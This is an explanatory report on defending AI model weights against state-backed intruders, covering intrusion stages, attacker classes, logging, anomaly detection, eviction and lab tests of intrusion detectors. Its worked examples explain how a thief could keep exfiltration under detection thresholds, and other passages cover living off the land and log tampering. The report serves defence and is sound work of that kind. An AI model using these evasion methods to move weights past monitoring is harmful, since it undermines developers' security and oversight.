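# Defending AI model weights against advanced persistent threats: what conventional security provides and what weight theft requires in addition

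## What model weights are, where they are kept and who might steal them

An AI model such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which hold what the model has learned; the program only specifies how a computer should multiply and add them. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and knows the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, can run the model without the consent of the company that trained it, and possibly without its knowledge.

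The advanced persistent threat (APT) is the hardest thief for a developer to keep out. An APT is a skilled, well-funded intruder, often working for a state, that chooses a target and stays hidden in its systems for a long time. Companies and governments have been defending ordinary secrets against such intruders since the 2000s, and much of what they learned applies to weights. But a weight file differs from ordinary secrets because it is enormous and its owner has to keep it in use around the clock on machines that process requests from strangers.

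### What a thief gets

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a row of numbers, multiplies that row by one table of weights after another, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. The weights start random. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across trillions of tokens.

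Engineers call each of these learned numbers a parameter, and the size of the file follows from a multiplication:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Makers of closed models seldom publish how large their models are. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in the model card for *Kimi K3*. At 16 bits each, a common precision in training, those parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes. Developers often round finished weights to fewer bits to save memory, and at 4 bits the same model would need 1.4 terabytes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the actual download is 1.56 terabytes, which works out to about 4.5 bits per parameter.

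A portable drive could hold a leading model's weights, but they are huge compared with the passwords and emails that intruders usually steal over a network. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts on the subject. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) assumes that leading models fill terabytes and will keep growing, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent. However, a thief can shrink the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models a theft in which the intruder compresses the weights before sending them and does not need to preserve them in the form the owner uses.

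Model weights are worth stealing because training is expensive. RAND cites reports of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Those sums paid for computing power, and anyone reproducing the models legitimately would also need data and research. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. The largest models still require data-centre hardware (the listing for Kimi K3 names a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as a compatible platform), so a lone hacker might do better to sell the weights than to use them.

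*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes stolen weights as "immediate, deployable capability". A thief can run the model or train it further for a new purpose without doing any research. A developer can monitor how customers use its model and cut off those who abuse it, but it cannot do this with a stolen copy or get the copy back. RAND counted one case by 2024, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

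Two other kinds of loss are easy to confuse with weight theft. One is distillation, which the online catalogue PromptRiskDB files under model extraction. An outsider sends many questions to a model through its public interface and trains a second model on the answers. The second model imitates the first, but the outsider never obtains the original weights. The other is theft of the know-how for training models. This know-how can leak in a single conversation, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, but it helps only a thief who has the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

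### Where plain copies exist

Weights start out in a training cluster, spread across the memory of thousands of chips. The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights from which the run can resume if hardware fails. Training one model therefore produces many checkpoints, and the late ones, which exist before the developer has announced anything, are almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

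Checkpoints and finished weights then go into storage, often at a cloud provider. Encryption is most effective here, because a thief who copies an encrypted checkpoint without the key gets a terabyte of unreadable data. Even the lowest of RAND's five levels of protection includes some encryption of stored weights. The second adds a key management system (a dedicated service that holds the keys) and a ban on moving weights over public or unencrypted channels.

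Encryption stops protecting the weights when a computer has to use them. Chips cannot multiply encrypted weights at a practical speed, so ordinary training machines hold them unencrypted, as do inference servers, which load the finished model and answer users' requests. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to protect data during processing. RAND lists it only at the fourth level, with the qualification "when available".

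Inference servers are the most exposed of these places. A popular model runs on many of them at once, and customers expect an answer at any hour, so a developer can't disconnect them from the internet as it could an archive. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) assumes the worst case, in which an intruder fully controls an inference server. The defender is helped by the size of the weights and by the predictability of the server's work, which is to multiply matrices and send out text. However, users make so many requests each day that the intruder can hide stolen data among the answers. The paper doesn't cover uploads through a developer's laptop or the physical theft of a machine, so a developer with perfectly secure inference servers would still have to close those routes.

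Laptops are a concern because researchers also need to work with the model. They fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data) and test it, and the easiest way to do either is to take a copy. RAND observes that most of this work does not require free access to the whole file. Its second security level therefore keeps weights off laptops and other local devices, and its third requires staff to use a software interface that makes copying harder. RAND also lists additional, less secure copies among the ways to bypass a security system entirely, so spare copies are dangerous even when the main store is secure.

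Some copies leave the developer's network entirely. A company may let another organisation run its model on that organisation's own machines, or may hire a specialist to train and serve models on its behalf. Fireworks AI, one such specialist with more than 10,000 customers, had two break-ins in October 2026. In the first, intruders misused internal Fireworks credentials and reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports. In the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and got from there to Fireworks itself (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Customers who entrusted their models to Fireworks were therefore also relying on the security of its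 suppliers. Neither account mentions the loss of a complete leading model.

### The stages of an intrusion

NIST, the US standards agency, defines an advanced persistent threat (APT) as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that combines several means of attack, which may be digital, physical or based on deception. It establishes footholds inside an organisation to extract information or disrupt the organisation's work, immediately or later. It keeps trying over an extended period and adapts when the defender resists, whereas an ordinary criminal moves on to an easier target. RAND adds that most APTs go undiscovered for years, but the work it cites is a study of how long unknown software flaws last, not how long attackers go undetected.

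The American non-profit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of the techniques intruders use once they have picked a target. Its *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise* sorts these techniques into fourteen columns, roughly in the order of an attack. Six of those columns are enough to describe a theft of weights from beginning to end.

An intruder can enter a company's systems far from where the weights are kept. They might trick an employee into giving up a password, exploit software that the company has not updated, or come in through a supplier, as at Fireworks. At this point a weight thief wants a person, account or machine with some connection to the model, such as the account of an engineer who maintains the training cluster. The intruder then secures a foothold, perhaps with a hidden program or a second account, so that a restart or a new password does not end the operation. Weight thieves have a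 particular reason to stay and wait, since the model they want may still be in training.

A normal staff account at a well-run company cannot read a checkpoint, so the intruder looks for greater privileges. Either administrator rights over the cloud account or the right to install software on inference servers would be enough. Access to the key management system is also valuable because it lets the intruder decrypt copies of the weights.

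The next stage is lateral movement, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes as moving through several systems and accounts. CISA says intruders sometimes do this with legitimate credentials and the operating system's own tools, which may be stealthier than bringing in new software. A thief of weights tries to get from the office network to the research cluster, and then to a storage system or an inference server, while working out which machine holds which model.

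At the collection stage, an intruder gathers what is worth stealing. MITRE's *AI Artifact Collection* lists models and datasets as examples. Developers usually split a large model across many files, and a thief who misses one has a broken model. The thief also needs the model's architecture and, preferably, the code that runs it. If the thief assembles everything on one machine before sending it out, terabytes must first cross the internal network, and that much traffic could look suspicious.

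Exfiltration, the removal of the data from the defender's systems, comes last. MITRE's *Exfiltration* describes intruders sending data over the channel they use to control the compromised machines, or over another one, sometimes limiting the size of each transmission. A stolen password can be sent out in an instant, but sending out weights may take longer than all the earlier stages together. An upload limit, which caps the data that can leave the machines holding the weights, takes effect at this stage.

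The intruder also hides throughout. Defence evasion is the longest column in MITRE's matrix, with 47 techniques compared with nine for exfiltration. These counts give some idea of the variety a defender has to watch for, but they don't measure how often intruders use each technique.

### Five classes of attacker

Few thieves could carry out every stage of such an operation, and a developer needs a way to decide which thieves it is trying to stop. RAND sorts attacks by "operational capacity" (OC), a rough measure of the people, time and money behind one operation, and matches each class with a security level (SL). The figures below follow RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

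| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget, up to | Matching level of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs; untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop them |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | $1 million | SL3: likely to stop them |
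| OC4 | Leading state groups on standard operations | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | SL4: likely to stop most |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system also has everything that SL1 to SL3 require. APTs in NIST's sense belong mainly in the bottom two rows, though the more capable criminal groups in OC3 come close. Insiders share a row with the syndicates because RAND judged that robust defence against either takes a similar investment. Defending against insiders still requires different measures, because an employee who already has access to the weights can skip most of the stages above.

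An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation and ten times as many people. OC4 operations are fairly routine for the states that can mount them. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred a year, which is believable given that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports that RAND cites. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that a leading state cares about most. For OC5, RAND no longer describes a system that "can likely thwart" an attack, only one about which somebody could plausibly make that claim.

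RAND notes that states reuse their tools and networks of access across many operations, so one more operation costs them far less than the budgets suggest. A developer is therefore not safe just because the budget for a break-in exceeds the value of its model. The scale also mostly assumes a foreign state that wants to take the weights in secret. RAND expects developers to have a significantly harder time than its analysis implies in countries whose own intelligence services are prepared to use state power at home.

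## How organisations detect and contain advanced persistent threats

An organisation targeted by a capable state should expect some attacks to succeed. NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2025), a draft of security rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, is based on the premise that an APT may get through even very good defences. Contractors therefore need ways to detect intruders who are already inside and to limit the damage from intrusions they have not detected. The final edition, Pillitteri and Ross's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026), replaced rules from 2021, and NIST lists access control and network segmentation among the areas it expanded. An AI company has to follow these rules only if a government contract includes them, but large organisations of every kind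 commonly use the methods behind them.

### The records defenders use

Detection starts with logs, the records of events that computers, network devices and cloud services write as they run. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), a manual for civilian US agencies, lists the logs likely to contain traces of each stage of an intrusion. The following kinds of log cover most of the steps from a stolen password to exfiltration.

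| Record | What an entry contains | A possible sign of an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins | Account, device, network address, time, success or failure | One account signs in from two distant cities within an hour |
| Processes on each machine | Program, exact command, account that ran it | A sales assistant's computer runs an administrator's tool |
| Network flows | The two machines, the time, the amount of data | Two office computers that never had contact start exchanging files |
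| Name lookups | The machine and the internet name it looked up | A server with no business on the internet looks up an unfamiliar name |
| Cloud control actions | Account and the setting or resource it changed | Somebody creates a new administrator account at night |

A flow record shows which machines communicated and for how long, but not what they sent. Computers find each other by number, so a machine connecting to a website by name must first look up the site's number. These name lookups are useful to defenders because even a hidden program usually has to find its controller somehow.

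A single log seldom shows a whole theft. Suppose an intruder signs in with an engineer's password at two in the morning, runs a program that bundles files, and sends the result to a rented server abroad. The first event appears in the sign-in log, the second in one machine's process log, and the third in the network flow records. Each could have an innocent explanation, so defenders have to match the three by account, machine and time to recognise the theft.

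Much of the practical advice on logging is about making that match possible. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote a 2024 guide, *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, with agencies from eight other countries, including CISA, the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The guide recommends that all systems use one log format and one time standard, ideally with timestamps to the millisecond. Organisations should send their logs to a central store. Selected entries then go to a security information and event management system (SIEM), a program that searches and combines them and raises alarms.

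Storing logs centrally also protects them from intruders, who are known to edit or delete the logs on machines they control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping the central store on a separate part of the network, where very few people can change anything. They also warn that default storage periods are often too short and that many systems overwrite their oldest entries once the disk is full. An organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, so one that keeps its logs for 90 days may never learn how the intruder got in or what they took.

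No large organisation can examine everything it records. The guide ranks log sources by how likely an intruder is to target each system and how much harm that would cause. Critical systems and valuable data come first, followed by internet-facing systems and then the servers that manage identities. Staff computers rank tenth and domain name lookups thirteenth. An AI developer's inference servers would fall into both of the top two categories.

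### Known indicators, known techniques and unusual behaviour

The simplest way to search these records is to look for something defenders have already seen in another attack, such as the network address of an intruder's server or a distinctive string of characters in a malicious file. Security agencies and companies share lists of these indicators, and a SIEM can check every log entry against them. Matches are easy to find and fairly easy to interpret. But CISA cautions that network addresses and domain names have a limited "shelf-life", because intruders change them between campaigns, use different ones for different targets, and may switch mid-operation once they notice they have been detected. If a state group prepared new servers and programs for an attack on one AI company, none of them would match the lists.

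Defenders can instead write rules that detect an intruder's methods. They usually start with MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which separates tactics (the intruder's aim at each stage) from the techniques that achieve them and the exact procedures that particular groups follow. One such rule raises an alarm when an unexpected program reads the part of Windows' memory that holds sign-in secrets. It works against new tools as well as old ones, so an intruder has to find another method rather than just switch to a new address. CISA recommends such rules where possible but acknowledges that they are harder to apply and verify.

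Detection systems are weak against intruders who use only the legitimate tools already on a machine, a technique called living off the land. Volt Typhoon, a group that has targeted critical infrastructure since mid-2021, has relied on it almost exclusively, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. The group used Windows' own administration programs to copy the database that holds a network's account names and scrambled passwords. Administrators run those programs for legitimate work, so a rule that flags every use will mostly produce false alarms.

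Logs may also mislead. The NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory on intrusions into telephone and internet companies, describes intruders who altered routers so that the logs could show their actions as coming from inside the victim's network. They also set up encrypted connections of a kind the victim would expect to see. A rule that flags strange connections from outsiders would miss both.

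Anomaly detection, the third method, raises an alarm when activity departs from the organisation's normal routine. It needs no prior knowledge of the attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider it central to finding intruders who live off the land, and note that Volt Typhoon's activity would look abnormal compared with business as usual, even though the tools were legitimate. Anomaly detection also raises false alarms, because plenty of harmless activity is unusual too. People work late, travel and change jobs, and engineers move large files without warning anyone.

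### Anomaly detection step by step

To set up a detector, an organisation first chooses its features, the quantities it will measure. These might be the hour of each sign-in, the number of machines an account contacts or the bytes a server sends out. The detector can't find activity that doesn't show up in its features, so one that only counts bytes will miss a sign-in from a stranger's laptop.

The software then builds a baseline, a description of what is normal for each feature, from a period of past activity. It usually does this separately for each account or machine, because a night-shift technician and an accountant have different routines. CISA wants defenders to establish the baseline before any incident. If an intruder is already active during the period used to build it, the baseline will include the intruder's activity as normal.

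The detector then scores each new observation by its distance from the baseline. Take an invented server that sends out 400 gigabytes on an average day. The total varies, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 20 gigabytes. A common score is

score = (today's volume − average volume) ÷ standard deviation

A day with 450 gigabytes scores 2.5. The organisation has to choose which score triggers an alarm. With the threshold at 3, the server can send up to 460 gigabytes in a day without triggering one. If its daily totals follow a bell curve, harmless traffic will cross that threshold about once in two years, but a company with a thousand such servers would get more than one false alarm a day from this feature alone. Lowering the threshold to 2 would raise that to about 23 a day. NIST's current guide to handling intrusions, *Incident Response Recommendations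 and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), advises organisations to tune their monitoring until false alarms and missed attacks are both at "acceptable levels", which each organisation has to define for itself.

Suppose an intruder wants to take 1,500 gigabytes from this server, slightly less than the size of the published Kimi K3 download. The threshold is 3, and the intruder adds an equal part of the data to the server's ordinary traffic each day.

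| Stolen data per day | Days needed | Typical daily score | Expected alarms during the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 GB | 1 | 75 | 1 |
| 100 GB | 15 | 5 | about 15 |
| 30 GB | 50 | 1.5 | about 3 |
| 10 GB | 150 | 0.5 | about 1 |

Thieves who copy data out quickly get caught. The slowest thief triggers roughly one alarm in five months, on a day when the server was already busy with other traffic, and the analyst who investigates will find that total transfers were a few gigabytes over the alarm threshold.

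An intruder who knows the baseline can do better than that. If they can read the server's traffic counter, they can wait until late in the day and send enough data to bring the total to 440 gigabytes. This adds about 40 gigabytes on an average day, so the theft takes less than six weeks. The score stays around 2, so there are no extra alarms.

The defender can respond by totalling the data over longer periods. Thirty ordinary days come to 12,000 gigabytes with a standard deviation of about 110, because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. The intruder who tops up each day to 440 gigabytes adds some 1,200 a month, which scores 11. A thief who takes 10 gigabytes a day scores 2.7, just short of an alarm. A detector could also measure how suspiciously steady the topped-up daily totals are.

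These calculations assume that traffic doesn't grow and that each day's total is independent of the last. Real traffic changes as services gain or lose customers and release new features. If this server's legitimate traffic rises by a tenth in a month, the increase is 40 gigabytes a day, the same amount the thief was adding. Detectors have to update their baseline periodically to keep up, and an update during a slow theft will count the stolen data as normal traffic. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest an alarm by default for large or continuous exports of data. This works well for an archive, but an inference server exports data continuously in normal operation.

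Defenders can also look at features other than volume. After scoring, software groups alarms that share an account, a machine or a period of time. A night-time sign-in, a new program set to run every hour and a week of slightly high traffic might each score too low to investigate, but they deserve a look if they occur on the same server in the same week. An intruder who keeps the volume down must therefore also keep the sign-ins, programs and connections unremarkable for as long as the theft lasts.

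Nelson and colleagues observe that there are generally so many suspicious events that software must reduce them to a number people can read. An analyst then has to investigate those that remain. The analyst first checks for a harmless explanation, such as an administrator installing updates from home, then looks for related activity in other logs and builds a timeline. If the evidence meets criteria that the organisation set in advance, the analyst declares an incident. Official guidance recommends these methods on the basis of the agencies' experience with intrusions. The Australian guide gives no figures for how often the methods detect intruders, which researchers have tried to measure separately.

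### Hunting and decoys

Some defenders search their systems for intruders who have got past existing controls, without waiting for an alarm. This is called threat hunting. NIST's catalogue of controls, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *RA-10 Threat Hunting*, lets each organisation decide how often to do it. A hunter starts with a guess about what an intruder would do. For example, if a thief had taken over the backup account, the storage logs might show it reading files outside the usual backup hours. The hunter then searches months of records for that pattern. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call hunting particularly effective against living off the land. However, hunting depends on good logs and skilled people, and a hunter who finds nothing may have guessed wrong about what the intruder would do.

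Decoys lure intruders into revealing themselves. CISA suggests fake accounts and "honeytokens", which are made-up pieces of data that nobody has a reason to touch. An AI developer might leave a worthless file named after an unreleased model in a place that only an intruder would explore. Hardly anyone opens such a file by accident, so an alarm from it is more likely to indicate an intruder than an alarm from a busy server. Defenders with more resources can steer an intruder into a false network and study their methods there. A careful thief who already knows which machine holds the real weights will avoid these decoys.

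### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Detection takes time, and the access controls already in place affect what an intruder can do in the meantime. The oldest of these is least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. In its advice to agencies recovering from a Russian espionage campaign, CISA (2021) recommends a separate administrator account for each kind of task and special workstations for using these accounts. If an administrator reads email and manages servers from the same account, anyone who steals the password gains access to both. For the most sensitive operations, NIST adds dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve an action. To export a checkpoint, a thief would then need two accounts, or an insider would need an accomplice.

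Segmentation divides a network into zones and controls the traffic between them, so that an intruder in one zone can't easily reach another. The strictest form blocks every connection except those with a documented need. CISA calls this the standard for devices at the edge of a network. It also recommends blocking or closely monitoring traffic between ordinary staff computers, which seldom need to connect to each other directly and which intruders use to reach other systems. Nelson and colleagues note that such barriers also slow an intruder down. Each barrier also gives the intruder another chance to make a mistake that a defender might notice.

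Zero trust extends this idea. Older company networks checked users when they connected and then largely trusted them. A zero-trust system checks the user's identity, the state of the device and the permission for the particular resource at each request, even when the request comes from inside the network. NIST lists zero-trust designs, firewalls and very small network zones as ways to isolate the systems that hold the most sensitive information.

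This stops an intruder who has only gained access to the network. It does much less against one who controls a real engineer's account and laptop, because their requests can pass the same checks as the engineer's. The identity system also becomes a target. In the Russian campaign, which began with malicious code hidden in updates of SolarWinds' network management software, CISA found that the intruders compromised the systems that verify users' identities. That let them bypass the second sign-in check and move from office networks into Microsoft's cloud.

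### Removing the intruder

Disconnecting and wiping an infected machine as soon as analysts confirm an intrusion can make matters worse when the intruder is an APT. Such intruders often keep several footholds, and some watch how the defenders respond. If a machine they control suddenly goes offline, they know they have been found. They can then switch to another foothold, replace the programs and addresses the defenders have learned to recognise, and delete evidence of their activity, leaving the defenders unable to see them.

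The NSA (2025) therefore advises organisations to understand all of an intruder's access before taking any step the intruder could notice. CISA tells investigators to contact the users of compromised machines by phone, since the intruder may be reading their email, and to avoid uploading malware samples to public analysis sites, where the malware's maker might find them. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an intruder continue indefinitely on machines nobody checked.

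Letting an intruder stay while investigators map the intrusion is also risky, as CISA acknowledges. Nelson and colleagues note that the intruder could use the time to gain more access or break into other systems. For model weights, the case for acting early is probably stronger once a transfer is under way. A company can change stolen passwords but can't recall stolen weights, and interrupting the transfer halfway may keep a good part of the file from the thief. If the thief is still looking for the server that holds the weights, the usual argument for waiting still applies.

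Investigators also have to preserve evidence before they change anything. A computer's working memory can hold programs and keys that exist nowhere on its disk, and a restart erases them. CISA recommends copying both memory and disk. US officials quoted by TechTarget say that well-meaning administrators destroy this evidence and alert the intruder by intervening immediately.

Containment stops the intrusion from spreading. Defenders isolate the affected machines and zones, block the intruder's connections and withdraw the privileges of accounts they no longer trust. Eviction removes every foothold, as nearly as possible at the same time. CISA's instructions to the agencies hit hardest in the SolarWinds campaign give an idea of the scale. After the investigation, an agency was to work through these steps in order:

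1. Disconnect the whole network from the internet.
2. Reset the master secret behind Windows sign-in tickets, then reset it again. Windows keeps accepting the previous version after one reset, so an intruder who had stolen it could go on forging tickets.
3. Remove the malicious programs found earlier, and check the software on network devices against clean copies from the manufacturer.
4. Cancel any sign-in tokens that nobody can account for, and rebuild the machines the intruder altered.
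5. Take back control of the administrator accounts and change every password and key, including those that programs and network devices use.
6. Cut the link between the office network and the cloud, and clean up the cloud accounts separately.
7. Restart all servers and workstations, verify each step and only then reconnect.

CISA expected an agency to be offline for three to five days. An agency that couldn't show that all activity on its accounts was harmless had to assume the intruder held the highest administrator rights on the affected server. The same procedure would interrupt service for days at an AI company with customers around the clock, so the company would be strongly tempted to do less than the full procedure.

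The order of eviction steps matters because an early mistake undoes the later work. A new password is useless if the intruder is still on the machine where its owner types it. Defenders have found this sequencing hard enough that CISA released software to help. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) introduces the program, which draws on a database of countermeasures and builds a plan from the techniques defenders have observed, so it can't plan for a foothold they missed.

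Wiping a disk doesn't always remove a sophisticated intruder's malicious code, which can survive in the machine's firmware. Nelson and colleagues say that an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system when it can't establish everything a highly skilled intruder did. When NIST published its earlier guide in 2012, most recoveries took a day or two, but they now often take weeks or months. CISA tells defenders to continue monitoring after recovery for signs that the intruder has come back, and to resume the investigation if they find any.

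## Laboratory tests of anomaly detection

A company can't tell from its own logs how many intruders its detectors miss. Researchers therefore test detectors on recordings of staged attacks, where they know which events were malicious. Many anomaly detectors scored close to perfect on these recordings. Since 2025, several teams have repeated the tests under stricter rules, with much worse results.

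### The DARPA recordings

Most of this research relies on exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that in DARPA's Transparent Computing programme, security experts carried out multi-stage attacks on a test network while scripts imitated users' everyday work. The machines were real, ran several operating systems and logged nearly everything their programs did. DARPA also published an account of each attack, which researchers use to label the malicious events.

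A larger exercise, Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC), produced more than 17 billion events. *Stepping out of Flatland* (2023) says it involved about 500 computers, while *OCR-APT* (2025) says 1,000. The recording covers seven days, with attacks only in the last three. The attackers targeted 27 machines, and less than 0.001% of the data is malicious, according to *TapTree* (2023).

### Three detectors

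The leading detectors turn these logs into a provenance graph, a map of how information moved through a computer. Each program, file and network connection is a node, and each event, such as a program reading a file, is a timestamped arrow between two nodes. An analyst can follow the arrows back from a suspicious file to the program that wrote it, then to the network connection through which that program arrived.

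*KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with one of DARPA's attacks. The attackers exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser and installed a program with administrator rights, which fetched two more programs. A few days later they took over the computer's mail program and used it to scan the network. About 3,119 of the 32.4 million log entries, or roughly one in 10,000, belonged to the attack.

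The detector Kairos trains on harmless activity from before the attack. For each new event, a neural network tries to reconstruct the event from the recent history of the nodes involved, and a large error counts as an anomaly. Kairos then links periods in which the same suspicious nodes appear, so it can connect steps that happened some time apart. It raises an alarm if the combined score of the linked periods is high enough. For the Firefox attack, it produced a summary graph with only 29 arrows, which left out some of the attackers' steps and included a few events that DARPA's account did not mention.

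Orthrus, a detector from 2025, learns to predict what kind of event will connect two nodes. Its developers checked the DARPA data by hand and found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes in each recording, where earlier researchers had labelled thousands. Bilot and Pasquier (2025) report in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* that Orthrus found at least one node of every attack in six recordings, with fewer false alarms than five competing detectors.

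The same researchers then tried dropping most of the graph. Their detector, Velox, uses only the names at the two ends of each event (file paths, commands and network addresses) and a small neural network that predicts the event type. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading detectors in a common framework and found that Velox matched or beat them on five of seven DARPA datasets. Bilot and Pasquier had not expected names alone to work so well, and they took the result partly as a reason to doubt that the DARPA recordings are realistic.

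### Why rare attacks cause so many false alarms

Suppose a company's machines log 10 million events a day, of which 10 belong to an intrusion. A detector flags 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The second column below shows the results for this detector, and the third shows the results for a detector with a false-positive rate a hundred times lower.

| | 0.1% false positives | 0.001% false positives |
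|---|---|---|
| Malicious events flagged | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Harmless events flagged | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 0.1% | about 9% |
| Analysts' time at 10 minutes per alarm | about 1,670 hours | about 18 hours |

Keeping up with the first detector's alarms would take more than 200 analysts working eight-hour days, and they would dismiss about a thousand alarms for every real one. The second would need only two or three analysts. But on a larger network, even a very low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. OpTC averaged about 2.4 billion events a day, so a rate of 0.001% would produce some 24,000 false alarms daily.

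The third column is optimistic, because a stricter threshold usually misses more attacks. The defender can tolerate some misses, since one good alarm may be enough to start an investigation. If a detector had an even chance of catching each of the ten malicious events, independently of the others, it would miss all ten in only about one in a thousand intrusions. But misses tend to come together, because a detector that classifies an intruder's tools as normal one day will probably do so the next.

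### What stricter tests found

Some of the best published results depend on how researchers scored the alarms. ThreaTrace, an earlier provenance-graph detector, has a reported precision of 94%, which would normally mean that 94% of its alarms were correct. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, found that only 7 of its 994 alarms pointed to a node on ThreaTrace's own list of malicious nodes. The scoring rule counted malicious nodes as detected if they were within two steps of an alarm, and ignored false alarms within two steps of a malicious node. An analyst would not have that list and would have to investigate all 994 alarms.

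Moon and colleagues also found that the released code of Orthrus, Velox, ThreaTrace and a fourth detector, Magic, uses the correct answers for the test data to choose a version of the model or an alarm threshold. A company can't do this, because it doesn't know in advance which events are malicious. When the researchers removed this advantage from four configurations, the average scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the ranking stayed the same.

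The choice of threshold also affects the number of false alarms. A common method sets it at the highest score that any harmless node reached during a trial period, so a short trial tends to produce a low threshold. In one experiment, using only part of the trial day raised the typical number of false alarms from 2 to 464.

*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compares several detectors with an almost trivial rule, which flags any program that isn't on a list of every program name and path in the training data. The researchers set the other detectors' thresholds without using data from the test period. The table gives each detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector finds most of the malicious programs and raises few false alarms. Theseus is a detector more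 complex than the rule that the researchers built for comparison.

| DARPA recording | List of known programs | Velox | Orthrus | Magic | Theseus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.251 |

The simple list has the highest score in every row, and most scores are poor. But they understate how useful some detectors are for raising a first alarm. On Cadets, 88% of Velox's alarms were correct on average, but it flagged well under 1% of the malicious programs. That might still be enough to alert an analyst, who would then have to find the rest of the attack without much help.

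The list's success also shows how much the DARPA attackers depended on programs that had never run on those machines. Guerra and colleagues point out that an intruder who used only programs already on a machine could evade such a rule. Theseus performed nearly as well as the list only on Theia, whose logs contain 87% of the descriptive details, such as file paths and full commands, against 24% for Cadets. The researchers can't be sure that the fuller logs caused the difference, but the result suggests that a company should improve its logs before it buys a more elaborate detector.

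Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025) examined the recordings themselves in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*. The scripted harmless activity is repetitive, which makes it easy to recognise, and the staged attacks often look unlike anything in the training data. Both features raised the scores of all the detectors the researchers tested, including Kairos.

### Results on company computers

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five detectors on logs from customers of two commercial security services that together cover about 15,000 users. In one case, which resembles weight theft in some respects, an intruder had been sending sensitive information out of a Windows computer since before anyone installed a detector. The four days of training data therefore already included the theft.

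In one day of test data from this computer, Kairos flagged 2 of 16 malicious nodes and 5,320 harmless ones. Orthrus flagged 16 harmless nodes and no malicious ones. Nodlink, a detector that looks for programs with unusual names and commands, did far better at finding the intruder. On average it caught 11.4 of 12 malicious processes, because the theft was still rare compared with the computer's ordinary work. It also raised about 1,543 false alarms on this computer in one day.

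Real users change their habits more than scripts do. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of each program's activity was new compared with the training data. In one set of DARPA recordings, less than a fifth of the activity was new for more than 96% of programs. On a real computer, this was true of only about 65% of programs, and another 20% or so had entirely new activity. On a computer whose activity changed daily, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless nodes during a week with no attacks. Grouping similar alarms reduced the analysts' work by two thirds, but Nodlink's false-positive rate was still about 10%.

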